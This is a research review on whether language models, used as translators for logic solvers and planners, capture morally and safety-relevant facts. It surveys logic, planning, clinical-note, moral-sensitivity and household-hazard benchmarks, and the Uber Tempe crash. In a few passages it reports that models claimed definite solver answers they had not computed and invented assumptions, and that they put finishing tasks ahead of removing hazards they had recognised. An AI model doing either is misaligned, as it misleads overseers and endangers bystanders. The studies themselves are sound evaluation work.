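Models newer than GPT-4 show the same bias. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) ran LINC with five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On 204 FOLIO puzzles, LINC scored between 53% and 68%, and chain of thought scored between 56% and 77%. Their breakdown of Qwen2.5 7B's answers again shows LINC answering "uncertain" too often. They give the example of a model that uses both Dog and CuteDog without stating that a cute dog is a dog.

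Bansal and colleagues also tried 81 puzzles with the key nouns swapped for implausible ones, which leaves the logic unchanged. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 85% to 44% when it answered directly, and from 60% to 57% with LINC. Translation seems to keep a model from being misled by its expectations about the world. In the warehouse example this is also a drawback, because a reader needs such expectations to understand what the dripping mop implies.

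### Longer puzzles and distracting facts

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke also built puzzles of controlled difficulty, in which a true or false answer needed between one and seventeen steps of reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of the translate-and-solve method, split by the correct answer.

| Reasoning steps | Right answer "true" | Right answer "false" | Right answer "undetermined" |
|---|---|---|---|
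| 1–2 | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| 3–5 | 84% | 87% | 99% |
| 6–9 | 81% | 65% | 99% |
| 10–13 | 60% | 66% | 98% |
| 14–17 | 58% | 56% | 98% |

As the texts get longer, the method misses more of the conclusions it should reach, but it still almost never reaches one that doesn't follow. This is what we would expect if the translator more often loses or garbles a link in the chain of reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing difficulty of defining predicates, reusing them consistently and filling in the right arguments. The pattern is not unique to translation, since chain of thought also shows it on the longest puzzles, with lower scores of 43%, 29% and 94%.

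They then added distractions to the puzzles of six to nine steps. Copying existing facts and rules and changing the names made no consistent difference. Adding increasing numbers of unrelated but sensible facts and rules lowered the solver method's score from 86.7% to 83.7% and chain of thought's from 83.0% to 77.0%. A larger total number of facts lowered both scores more. Across all the controlled puzzles, the solver method scored 90.7% on the fifth with the fewest facts and 78.1% on the fifth with the most (45 to 107 facts).

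On this evidence, irrelevant material does little harm to translation. But the translator did not have to select the relevant facts, since it could translate every sentence and the solver would not use the irrelevant ones. The puzzle set also left out the hard cases. The experimenters checked that every entity and predicate in the underlying logic appeared in the English text, so no puzzle could depend on a fact that the text only implied. They also threw out puzzles on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's. A puzzle that mentioned a wet mop but no cleaner would probably have failed both checks.

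### Why a dropped fact rarely changes a score

All these studies mark the final answer, and most omissions don't change it. Olausson and colleagues used ProofWriter puzzles with 18.8 premises on average. If a puzzle has 19 premises, its proof uses six of them, and the translator drops one at random, the answer changes with probability 6/19, or about 32%. The probability is lower if a second proof reaches the same conclusion.

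If the right answer to a puzzle is "undetermined", omitting a premise can't change it, because under classical logic, removing premises never makes anything new provable. If a third of a test's puzzles are of this kind, the chance that a random omission affects the score is 2/3 × 6/19, or about 21%.

This also explains the last column of the table above. A translator that wrote down no premises would score 100% on the undetermined puzzles, so high accuracy on them is not evidence that the translation was complete. The same translator would score 33% overall on a test with equal numbers of each answer.

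LINC's majority voting also hides some omissions. If four of ten translations drop a fact, the majority answer is still right and counts as a success. An agent that translated that report only once would have a 40% chance of acting on a faulty translation.

Like overall recall, average accuracy on a benchmark gives little information about any single trigger fact. The benchmark uses one question, fixed in advance, and the facts relevant to it make up a fair share of the text. The trigger fact for an ethical rule, however, may appear in only one report out of thousands.

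### Assumptions that a contract leaves unstated

Real documents leave a lot unsaid, and *Know Your Limits*, by Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, measures how much this matters to formal reasoning. The researchers started from a dataset of non-disclosure agreements in which each example pairs a passage with a claim. The examples were already labelled, based on lawyers' ordinary reading, by whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is neutral. The researchers relabelled 400 of them by a stricter test, under which a passage supports a claim only if the claim follows with no added assumptions.

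Under the strict test, 89 examples, roughly one in five, moved to "neutral". In one neutral example, an agreement covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded", and the claim is that confidential information may include things said aloud. Nearly any reader would accept the claim, since speaking is a way of disclosing something, but its strict label is "neutral" because the passage never mentions speech. Two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were over whether a passage supported a claim or fell just short.

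The team then tested five models in several ways, including direct answers and a pipeline in which the model wrote formulas for a solver. A model can err by reading in too much and giving a definite answer where the strict label is "neutral". It can also miss something and answer "neutral" where the passage settles the claim.

| Share of all examples | Direct: reads in too much | Direct: misses something | Solver: reads in too much | Solver: misses something |
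|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 14.1% | 1.9% | 28.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.2% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 14.9% | 20.0% |

The same model, reading the same contracts, leans towards over-reading when it answers directly and towards missing things when the solver answers. (The solver columns leave out cases where the model's code never ran, which were 6% to 24% of the total for these three models.) Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the test, shifted in the same direction, with over-reading falling from 30.8% to 4.6% and missing rising from 3.0% to 7.2%. Its solver figures are uncertain, because the listed error types add up to about 12% of examples, while its reported accuracy implies an error rate of 25.5%. The figures for the fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, are also inconsistent.

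The harm from over-reading depends on the task. Much of it is inference that a sensible lawyer would make, and a translator with the same habit would probably have inferred from the mop that a cleaner was there. The strict pipeline is right to decline such inferences when the aim is proof, but not when it is to keep someone from being crushed.

The pipeline gives only limited evidence about an agent's translator. The model saw the claim before it translated the passage and was told to pick out the relevant clauses first, whereas a warehouse translator doesn't know which rule will need its facts. The researchers also did not score the choice of clauses separately, so their results don't distinguish errors in choosing clauses from errors in writing the formula.

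The instructions also told the models to write down any background assumptions, and the models sometimes invented them. One translation of a clause about returning materials on request added permissions and obligations that appear nowhere in the text. Prompting a model for unstated facts therefore produces some false ones too.

Skipping the solver and having the language model do the formal reasoning as well is risky. In that version of the test, models often reported a definite answer where running the formulas gave "neutral", as if they had executed the logic. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen.

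### Missing facts in planning problems

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, and PDDL, the standard language for such problems, treats any fact not listed in the starting state as false (the closed-world assumption). In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 translate ordinary-language problems into PDDL for a conventional planner. People wrote the rules for the actions, and GPT-4 supplied the starting facts and the goal. This worked far better than having GPT-4 plan on its own. Liu and colleagues traced most of the remaining failures to badly specified problem files. In one case GPT-4 left out the facts about which floor tiles connect to each other, and the planner found that the problem had no solution.

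That omission was easy to notice because the planner stopped. Whether an omission stops a planner depends on the part the fact plays, as a version of the warehouse problem shows:

```
Starting facts:  at(robot, aisle4), holding(robot, pallet), person_near
Goal:            pallet_lowered

Action lower_forks
    needs:       at(robot, aisle4), holding(robot, pallet)
    blocked by:  person_near
```

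As written, the problem has no solution until the person moves. If the translator drops holding(robot, pallet), the problem has no solution even after the aisle is clear, so the robot stays still and somebody goes to find out why. If the translator drops person_near, the planner immediately finds a short plan, even though the person has not moved.

The difference is the one drawn earlier between facts that permit an action and facts that restrain it. Losing a fact that actions only ever need can remove plans but never add them. The reverse is true of a fact that only ever blocks actions. A hazard is nearly always a blocking fact, so losing it makes the problem look easier. A lost precondition can also go unnoticed if the planner finds another route to the goal, as when the aircraft lands on the road because the empty field was left out of the problem.

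Whether the planner finds a plan is therefore a poor test of a translation. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Velez and colleagues, 2024) compared each problem file that a model wrote with a reference version to check whether both described the same problem. For GPT-4o, the planner could read 96.1% of the files and solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% matched the reference. So about 70 in every 100 files led to a working plan for a different problem from the one in the text.

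Those headline figures don't separate missing facts from wrong ones, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model. The domains were toy ones about stacking blocks and carrying balls between rooms. They contained no hazards, so the study can't show how often a model drops a fact that would have stopped the plan.

### Counting omissions and inventions in the same notes

Unlike the logic studies, a study of medical consultation summaries counted both kinds of error in the same documents and had experts judge them. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, had GPT-4 turn consultation transcripts into clinical notes under 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps. Clinicians checked the notes sentence by sentence against the transcripts and marked an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

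| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 |
| Omitted content | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 |

44% of inventions were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they still accounted for most of the major errors, with an average of about 0.6 major omissions and 0.2 major inventions per note across the 450 notes.

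The two rates have different denominators, so we can't conclude that omission is a little over twice as likely. The omission rate also looks misleadingly low because its denominator includes every sentence in the transcript, and much of a consultation is greeting, repetition and small talk that a good note should leave out. If, say, a fifth of the transcript sentences contained something that belonged in the note, 1,712 omissions would be about 17% of those. To measure recall for the facts that matter, someone has to mark those facts first, and the warehouse has the same problem with its trigger fact.

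The figures are also limited because they average over all 18 set-ups, including some the team was trying to improve on, and better prompts reduced the errors considerably. GPT-4 is also an old model. Several of the researchers work for Tortus, which sells this kind of software, although the company had little reason to exaggerate the omission rate. The clinicians could only catch omissions of what was in the transcript, so if a patient winced and said nothing, leaving that out would not be counted.

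An omission is easier to catch in a clinical note than in a belief base, because a doctor who was in the room reads the note and may notice that the chest pain is missing. The rule that looks for person_near checks only the belief base, so it can't detect that the model left out a person in the aisle.

### Whether models notice what is missing

One safeguard is to have a language model compare the report with the translation and look for gaps. How well that works depends partly on whether the model can notice missing text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models a document and a copy with parts deleted, then asking them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and changes to computer code from GitHub.

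A simple program can find the deletions perfectly by comparing the two files. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models at the time, had an F1 score of 69.6% on documents averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). F1 combines precision and recall, so it falls both when a model misses a deletion and when it reports one that never happened. The same generation of models did very well on the opposite task, finding a stray sentence planted in a long text.

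Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deletions because of how they process text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to let each position in a text draw on other positions. Attention can pick out the positions a planted sentence occupies, but a deletion leaves no positions to pick out. In support of this explanation, Fu and colleagues found that scores improved a good deal when they left a visible placeholder wherever they had removed something.

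The explanation is plausible, and the placeholder result fits it, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit. A model that reasons at length can go through the original line by line and look for each line in the copy. Models have become much better at such sustained work since early 2025, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is a poor guide to what a late-2026 model would do.

The translator's task is easier than this test in one respect, since a warehouse report is much shorter than 5,000 tokens, but it is harder to check because the translation is in a different language from the original. A reviewer has to judge whether in(cart, aisle4) captures the report's sentence about the cart and the mop, and can't settle that by comparing the two line by line. Even a model with a perfect score on *AbsenceBench* would not have protected the cleaner, because every missing item in that test appears in the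 original document, and the report on aisle 4 never mentioned her.

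## Experiments on whether models notice what matters morally

A reader who picks out the dripping mop in aisle 4 and ignores the humming charger has some idea of what is at stake when a pallet comes down. The translation tests didn't require that kind of judgement, but other researchers have tested it directly by giving a model a story or a scene and checking whether it finds the morally salient facts, those that bear on what ought to be done. They call this ability moral sensitivity. Their tests don't depend on settling the philosophers' dispute over whether moral sensitivity follows rules.

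### Twelve published stories

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested six language models in two experiments. The first used twelve short stories from four published collections, including the well-known case of Heinz, who can't afford the only drug that would save his dying wife. For each story, a model had to list up to five morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, give a reason for each, recommend an action, and name any further information that would help.

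Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions for three stories each, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each story. Another 590 people then compared answers two at a time, choosing the better one on each of the five tasks. From these votes the researchers calculated a score for each model with the Bradley-Terry method, which ranks players by the results of their matches. The public's score is fixed at zero, and a model's score β translates into a chance of winning:

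```
chance that a judge prefers the model's answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))
```

Four of the six models beat the public at picking out the salient features. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33, which means judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks.

### How a story gives its moral features away

Kilov and colleagues doubted that this result showed much moral sensitivity, because published stories do most of the selecting for the reader. Suppose somebody wrote up the warehouse case for a collection of this kind:

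> A robot is about to crush a cleaner who is kneeling beneath its load. Should it sacrifice her to finish on time?

Kilov and colleagues list five ways an author highlights the moral features of a case in advance, and this version uses all five.

1. The author keeps only the details whose moral importance is unmistakable. The cleaner stays in, and the paint tins are gone.
2. The wording carries a moral judgement. Here "crush" and "sacrifice" do the work that "steal", "lie" and "save" do in the published stories.
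3. The story ends in an explicit dilemma, which tells the reader that a moral decision is due.
4. The author removes things that might catch the eye without mattering, such as the weather, the décor or a brand name.
5. Readers expect a storyteller to mention only what is relevant, so they treat whatever remains as important.

A translator would find it hard to leave the person out of a story like that. The report on aisle 4 gives almost no such help, and the fifth habit could even mislead the translator, because the report mentions the charger as plainly as the mop.

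### Twelve new stories

In the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 30 real-life narratives from an unpublished database, had GPT-4o remove the morally loaded language, and set the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. An expert in moral philosophy picked the best twelve. In one, a man with power of attorney must decide whether to switch off his grandmother's life support, as she has asked. The story also includes irrelevant details such as her blue hair, the white walls and the cold day.

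This time 586 people judged the answers, and the competitors included professional philosophers. The table gives the scores for picking out salient features and, in brackets, the chance of beating the public.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
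| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |

Four models had outperformed the public, but now none did, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

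The reversal is real but modest. Even at Claude's score, judges would prefer its answer about 41 times in 100. On average, 73% of judges sided with the majority, but this overstates their agreement, because random voting would produce an average majority of about 64% with eight or nine votes per comparison.

The cause of the reversal is also unclear. The new stories had neutral wording and more irrelevant detail, but they were also unpublished, so they could not have been in the models' training data, as the Heinz dilemma may have been. The judges changed too, from mostly North American to mostly British. The human answers had an advantage in both experiments, because the researchers chose the best of about five for each story but took each model's first attempt. That advantage can't explain the change between the experiments, but it does mean that "worse than the public" overstates how poorly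 the models did. Kilov and colleagues add that differences in writing style may have swayed the judges.

The philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Perhaps ordinary people are already good at this, or perhaps judges without training in ethics couldn't recognise a better answer.

For the warehouse case, the bigger problem is that a preference between two answers doesn't show how many facts each one omits. If a model and a member of the public both overlook the same fact, the omission doesn't affect the comparison. The limit of five features also means that a model that noticed six had to leave one out. And most of the new stories state their decisive facts, even if they don't emphasize them. The closest to the dripping mop is about a volunteer who visits a home to see whether it suits a cat. He finds cluttered floors and three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to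 hug him. The story never mentions neglect, so the reader has to infer the possibility.

All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are poor evidence about the models that a designer would use now.

### Unpleasant stories and worse choices

Irrelevant material can also come before the case. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) started from psychology experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. The researchers collected 30 short texts and 30 images, some pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They excluded anything extreme enough to excuse a person from ordinary duties, such as a death in the family.

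They then put these distractors in front of moral questions from existing collections. In the simplest kind, the model chooses between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers read off the probability that the model assigned to each option and calculated:

```
moral action probability =
    p(follow the moral rule) / (p(follow the moral rule) + p(break it))
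```

Putting an unpleasant text before the question lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30 percentage points on average compared with no text, even in cases where the right answer was clear. Compared with a neutral text, the largest drop in any of the four models was a little over 10 points, so a neutral text alone would have produced roughly 20 points or more of Llama's drop.

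The other small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, shifted less. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant shift when it judged other people's behaviour. Images had much weaker effects, under two points. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made things worse for two of the small models. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

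These experiments measure what the models chose, so they leave open what the models noticed. A model could notice the injured victim every time and still assign a lower probability to helping, because it is predicting how someone in a bad mood would behave. Shaw and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen's written reasoning, which included speculation that the user's earlier experience might have put them in a bad mood.

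In a hybrid agent, the verified rules make that choice, so the warehouse robot would be safe from this fault unless an unpleasant preamble also changed which facts the translator wrote down. Shaw and colleagues did not test that, but a later study reused their texts and asked models to list the features of each case.

### A thousand cases with noise added

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion than the 2025 study, which some of them also worked on. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, consists of 1,000 one-paragraph cases written by GPT-5.4. The cases cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in four social settings, from close relationships to dealings with outsiders.

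The method works without an answer key. Human judges are expensive, and the researchers cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses on online survey platforms may be compromised, increasingly by people who use AI to answer. The 2025 study had recruited its judges through such a platform. Using a language model as the judge would assume that it already had the ability being tested. The researchers instead checked for consistency, because if the noise has no moral importance, a morally sensitive model should list the same features with or without it.

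The procedure has four steps.

1. A model reads the clean case and lists every morally relevant feature. It does this three times, and the researchers pool the lists without duplicates.
2. It does the same for five noisy versions. Three begin with an unpleasant, neutral or pleasant text from Shaw and colleagues, one has irrelevant details inside the story, and one follows an unrelated chat conversation.
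3. A separate program turns each feature into a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning, and a measure called cosine similarity compares features. A score of 1 means that the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, and lower scores mean less similar meanings.
4. Each feature in one list gets the score of its best match in the other list, and the researchers average these scores for the case.

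They also compared the features of 500 pairs of unrelated cases to find out what a bad score looks like. The average for those pairs is the model's floor.

| Model | Mean similarity, clean against noisy | Standard deviation | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.855 | 0.028 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.853 | 0.033 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.853 | 0.029 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.850 | 0.023 | 0.69 |
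| Gemma 4 31B | 0.849 | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.834 | 0.026 | 0.58 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.824 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.803 | 0.030 | 0.63 |

Every model scored well above its floor under every kind of noise, but the number of features changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues conclude that noise affects the format of the answer, such as how finely a model divides its points, more than the moral content. In support, they ran a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which scored near or below the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect a failure.

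The paper acknowledges several limits. A model that gave the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable while noticing nothing. The scores depend on a single program for comparing meanings. The changes in the number of features might be real moral changes that the measure is too coarse to register. All the cases are in English, the models reasoned at high effort, and analysing a written case is different from acting well in practice.

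The conflict with the 2025 results is smaller than it looks, because the models are about a year newer and the cases are different. When the researchers narrowed their pool to 1,000 cases, they favoured those that scored highest against a dictionary of morally charged words, and the details they added left the original wording unchanged. MORPH-1K therefore adds irrelevant details but keeps the charged language that the second 2025 experiment had removed. A model that can find a morally charged sentence among neutral ones may still miss the moral importance of a neutrally worded one.

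It is also hard to guarantee that added details are irrelevant, for the same reason that Tsu's yellow shoelaces sometimes matter. In the researchers' own example, a woman called Anika questions her family's tradition of dividing up the care of elderly relatives. The noisy version adds ticking clocks, creaking chairs and the fact that Anika is a nurse. Many people would think her profession is relevant to who looks after the relatives. However, two experts who checked 30 of the noisy cases agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

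### What a stable average can hide

Like overall recall, an average over all the features can stay high when a single decisive feature disappears. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model lists ten features for a clean case, and each has a match scoring 0.86 in the noisy version. If noise makes the model omit one of them, say the person under the pallet, and its best remaining match scores only 0.61, the average floor, then the average over all ten features is still 0.835.

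```
All ten features kept:   (10 × 0.86) / 10         = 0.860
One feature lost:        (9 × 0.86 + 0.61) / 10   = 0.835
```

The drop of 0.025 is smaller than the standard deviation for six of the eight models and about equal to it for the other two, so the score for that case would not look unusual. If the loss happened in one case in twenty, the benchmark average would fall by only 0.00125. Even a model that lost five of its ten features in every case would score 0.735, well above the floor.

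If anything, the illustration overstates how much the measure would penalise the omission. The lost feature comes from the same story as the other nine, so its best remaining match would probably score above the floor for unrelated stories. For example, "The cleaner could be injured" would score as fairly similar to "the company has a duty to keep staff safe", although only the first implies that someone is in the aisle.

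The direction of the comparison also matters. Checking how many features in the clean list have matches in the noisy one roughly measures recall, which a missing feature lowers slightly. Checking the noisy list against the clean one roughly measures precision, which the missing feature doesn't affect because the remaining nine all have matches. Kilov and colleagues report high scores in both directions.

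Pooling three answers hides further losses, as majority voting did in the LINC tests. If a model mentions a feature in 60% of its answers, at least one of three answers will mention it 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³).

It would help to know how similar two clean lists from the same model are, since no model words its answers identically twice. The researchers calibrated a floor but no ceiling. If two clean lists typically scored 0.90, and lost features scored 0.61, then Claude Opus 4.6's 0.855 would be consistent with losing about 15% of its features. If the ceiling were 0.86, it would have lost almost none. (Both ceilings are guesses.)

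Average similarity is a poor measure for a rule that depends on person_near alone. It is probably sensible for somebody who asks a model for moral advice, because the advice will rest on the general picture and nine features out of ten convey most of it. MORPH-1K also compares a model only with itself, so if a mop is the only sign of the cleaner and the model overlooks her in both the clean and noisy cases, its lists are still perfectly stable.

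### Noticing hazards in a simulated home

Several groups have tested whether models that accept images can notice a danger in a scene while carrying out a household task, since robots don't usually receive a written story. A robot can notice a hazard and do nothing about it, or refuse a task without noticing anything specific, so recognition rates need to be kept separate from rates of action and refusal.

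Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *IS-Bench*, built 161 tasks in a physics simulator with 388 safety risks, such as a stained plate that needs wiping before food goes on it. They asked each model to describe the risks before planning, and used GPT-4 to compare its description with a list of the actual risks. The model then carried out the task with a general reminder to consider risks.

| Model | Hazards named before planning | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
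|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 81.3% | 33.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0% | 76.3% | 38.8% |

When Lu and colleagues spelled out the safety conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro met 92.2% of them and GPT-4o met 91.2%. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is noticing the danger.

The models were much worse at precautions needed before a risky step than at those needed after it. With the general reminder, GPT-4o met 16.7% of the earlier precautions and 81.5% of the later ones, such as turning off the stove. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the later precautions from its record of its own actions, while the earlier ones depend on looking at the scene. Checking for people before lowering a pallet is a precaution of the earlier kind. When asked to list the risks first, GPT-4o met 44.8% of the earlier precautions, but it completed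 only 53.8% of its tasks, down from 81.3%.

One side experiment is directly relevant to the warehouse, where a captioning system may have written the report. Gemini 2.5 Pro named 47.8% of hazards from the images alone and 65.7% when boxes marked the objects in view. Giving models their own written captions of the scene didn't help, and it lowered most models' scores. Lu and colleagues think the captions were too general to record the details that made a scene dangerous. A translator working from such a caption wouldn't have those details.

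This test did not penalize false alarms when models named hazards. That may be why Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small model that completed fewer than 10% of the tasks, outscored Claude by naming 50.2% of the hazards.

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models remove hazards as well as recognize them. The simulated kitchens contained six kinds of hazard, such as a phone in a sink that a robot is about to use. One copy of a model judged whether a hazard was present. Another copy did the household task and had to remove the hazard before continuing. Each copy received either the image alone or the image with an accurate written description of the objects in view.

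| Model | Image only: named the hazard | Image only: removed it | With description: named the hazard | With description: removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 33.1% | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 39.5% | 7.3% | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 35.1% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 19.7% |

The accurate description raised Gemini's recognition by 40 points, so much of what it missed in the images came from failing to see the objects or their condition, not from failing to understand the danger. But Gemini often recognised a hazard without acting on it. It named 76.5% of trip hazards and removed 11.8%, apparently 13 and 2 of 17 scenes.

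Torres-Fonseca and colleagues think the models put finishing the task ahead of dealing with the hazard. Qwen3-VL 32B picked the expected next step 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard, so it could plan. When the researchers passed the judge's findings to the copy doing the task, it removed 32.5% of hazards, up from 19.7%, but the judge had identified 57.2%. The scoring was strict, since a model had to choose the one approved action and label it as removing a hazard.

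This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that models dealt with almost every danger they were told about. The results probably differ because Lu and colleagues gave the models the exact condition to satisfy, such as that the stove must be off, whereas the second copy in the kitchen test received at most a description of the problem and had to work out what to do.

A verified rule is meant to close the gap between recognising a hazard and acting on it. Once person_near is in the belief base, the robot waits even if its goal is to finish the job. The low removal rates therefore count in favour of the hybrid design, though the low recognition rates do not. The translator may also behave like the copy that was working on the task. If it is told to extract what the robot needs to lower a pallet, it may not mention a hazard that the same model would name when asked.

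High recognition rates also came with many false alarms. Nearly all the models reported a hazard in more than half of the kitchens where the researchers had not placed one. A warehouse robot with the same false-alarm rate would stop before more than half of its lifts into empty aisles.

### Refusals, injuries and video

Some benchmarks score whether an agent refuses a dangerous instruction. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) found that agents struggled to reject hazardous tasks, and that using a better language model improved planning but barely changed safety awareness. A refusal rate doesn't show whether an agent recognized the hazard, because an agent that refused every instruction would score perfectly on the hazardous ones. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) also argues that refusal is the wrong response in many cases, and that the robot should remove the hazard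 and carry on. In the pallet example, that means waiting until the cleaner has moved.

The ASIMOV benchmarks deal more directly with harm to people. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, with safety questions in text and images. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a technical report on Google's robot models, models are scored on how often their yes-or-no answers agree with human judgements of safety. The report describes the models' understanding as strong, but this is the developer's own assessment. Some of the questions draw on real injury reports, but asking whether something is safe already prompts a model to consider safety, so the score does not fully measure whether it would notice a danger unprompted.

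*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the second version, which adds video, physical constraints and better coverage of rare injuries. One type of question asks which of several listed injuries is most likely in a given scenario. In Kilov and colleagues' terms, this list highlights the danger in advance. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) found that models tended to score lower on images, video and actions than on text. When models had to reason about the robot's limits, physics and the image together, every model broke the safety constraints at least 30% of the time.

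*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tested whether models detect unsafe actions in household video, found that timing also matters. Models shown too few frames missed brief hazards, while too many frames added noise. Five frames per second worked best, which is far more information than a robot gets from a single report made five minutes earlier.

*EMBGuard* (2026) distinguishes a hazard, which is something in the scene that could cause harm, from a risk, which arises when the robot's action interacts with the hazard. For example, a cleaner in aisle 4 creates no risk until the robot starts to lower something. The researchers trained small models to name the hazardous element and explain the danger, and they report results comparable to those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

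The two simulated-home tests provide little evidence about whether models notice bystanders. The six kitchen hazards don't include a person in the way, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't model what human users do. A model that spots a phone in a sink might be better or worse at spotting a person behind a cart.

### From a noticed hazard to a predicate

All these tests count a model as noticing something if it mentions it in words or acts on it. None measures whether the noticed feature becomes a predicate in a rule. Some of the benchmarks use predicates to grade the model. Lu and colleagues, for example, wrote the stove condition as a formal goal that the stove is not switched on. The simulator checks this goal against the true state of the kitchen, and the model never has to write it.

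Both tests also marked the models' descriptions more leniently than a rule would. GPT-4 marked the answers in one test, and in the other a program checked whether the description implied the right hazard. Either could accept "somebody may be working near the cart" as a correct observation about aisle 4, but the robot's rule checks for person_near and would not find it.

The recognition rates could also underestimate the translator's recall, because these tests mostly use open questions about what is dangerous. A model might leave a person out of its answer but say yes if asked whether anyone is near the pallet. The rates are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the translator's recall.

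Researchers could measure the missing step with existing material. Gemini 2.5 Pro named 65.7% of the 388 household hazards, or about 255 if every hazard counted once. Researchers could give the same model the same scenes and a fixed list of predicates, ask it for logical facts, and count how many of the 255 appear under the exact names that the safety rules use. They would also need to include scenes without hazards to count false assertions.

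## Accident investigations in which a vehicle did not register a person

Two road accidents involved the same kind of failure between perception and rule. In both, the vehicle's sensors picked up a woman on the road, but its driving software didn't represent her in the form its collision rule needed. Neither vehicle used a language model to supply its rules with facts. Instead, software turned signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into labelled objects, and further software used those objects to decide when to brake or stop.

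Researchers who stage hazards in a simulated kitchen can count every hazard a model misses, whereas accident investigators have only one event to study. But investigators can often use logs to reconstruct that event to within a fraction of a second.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. A Volvo test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash without reporting any sensor fault.

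Uber's software had a rule that would have protected her. If the predicted path of a detected object crossed the car's own path, the car had to change its plan or take evasive action. To establish this trigger fact, the software first labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that kind of object and from the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history.

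The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, gives the example of an object in a traffic lane that the software has just labelled "bicycle". The software gave such an object the goal of moving along the lane with the traffic. It gave no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's way.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
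|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
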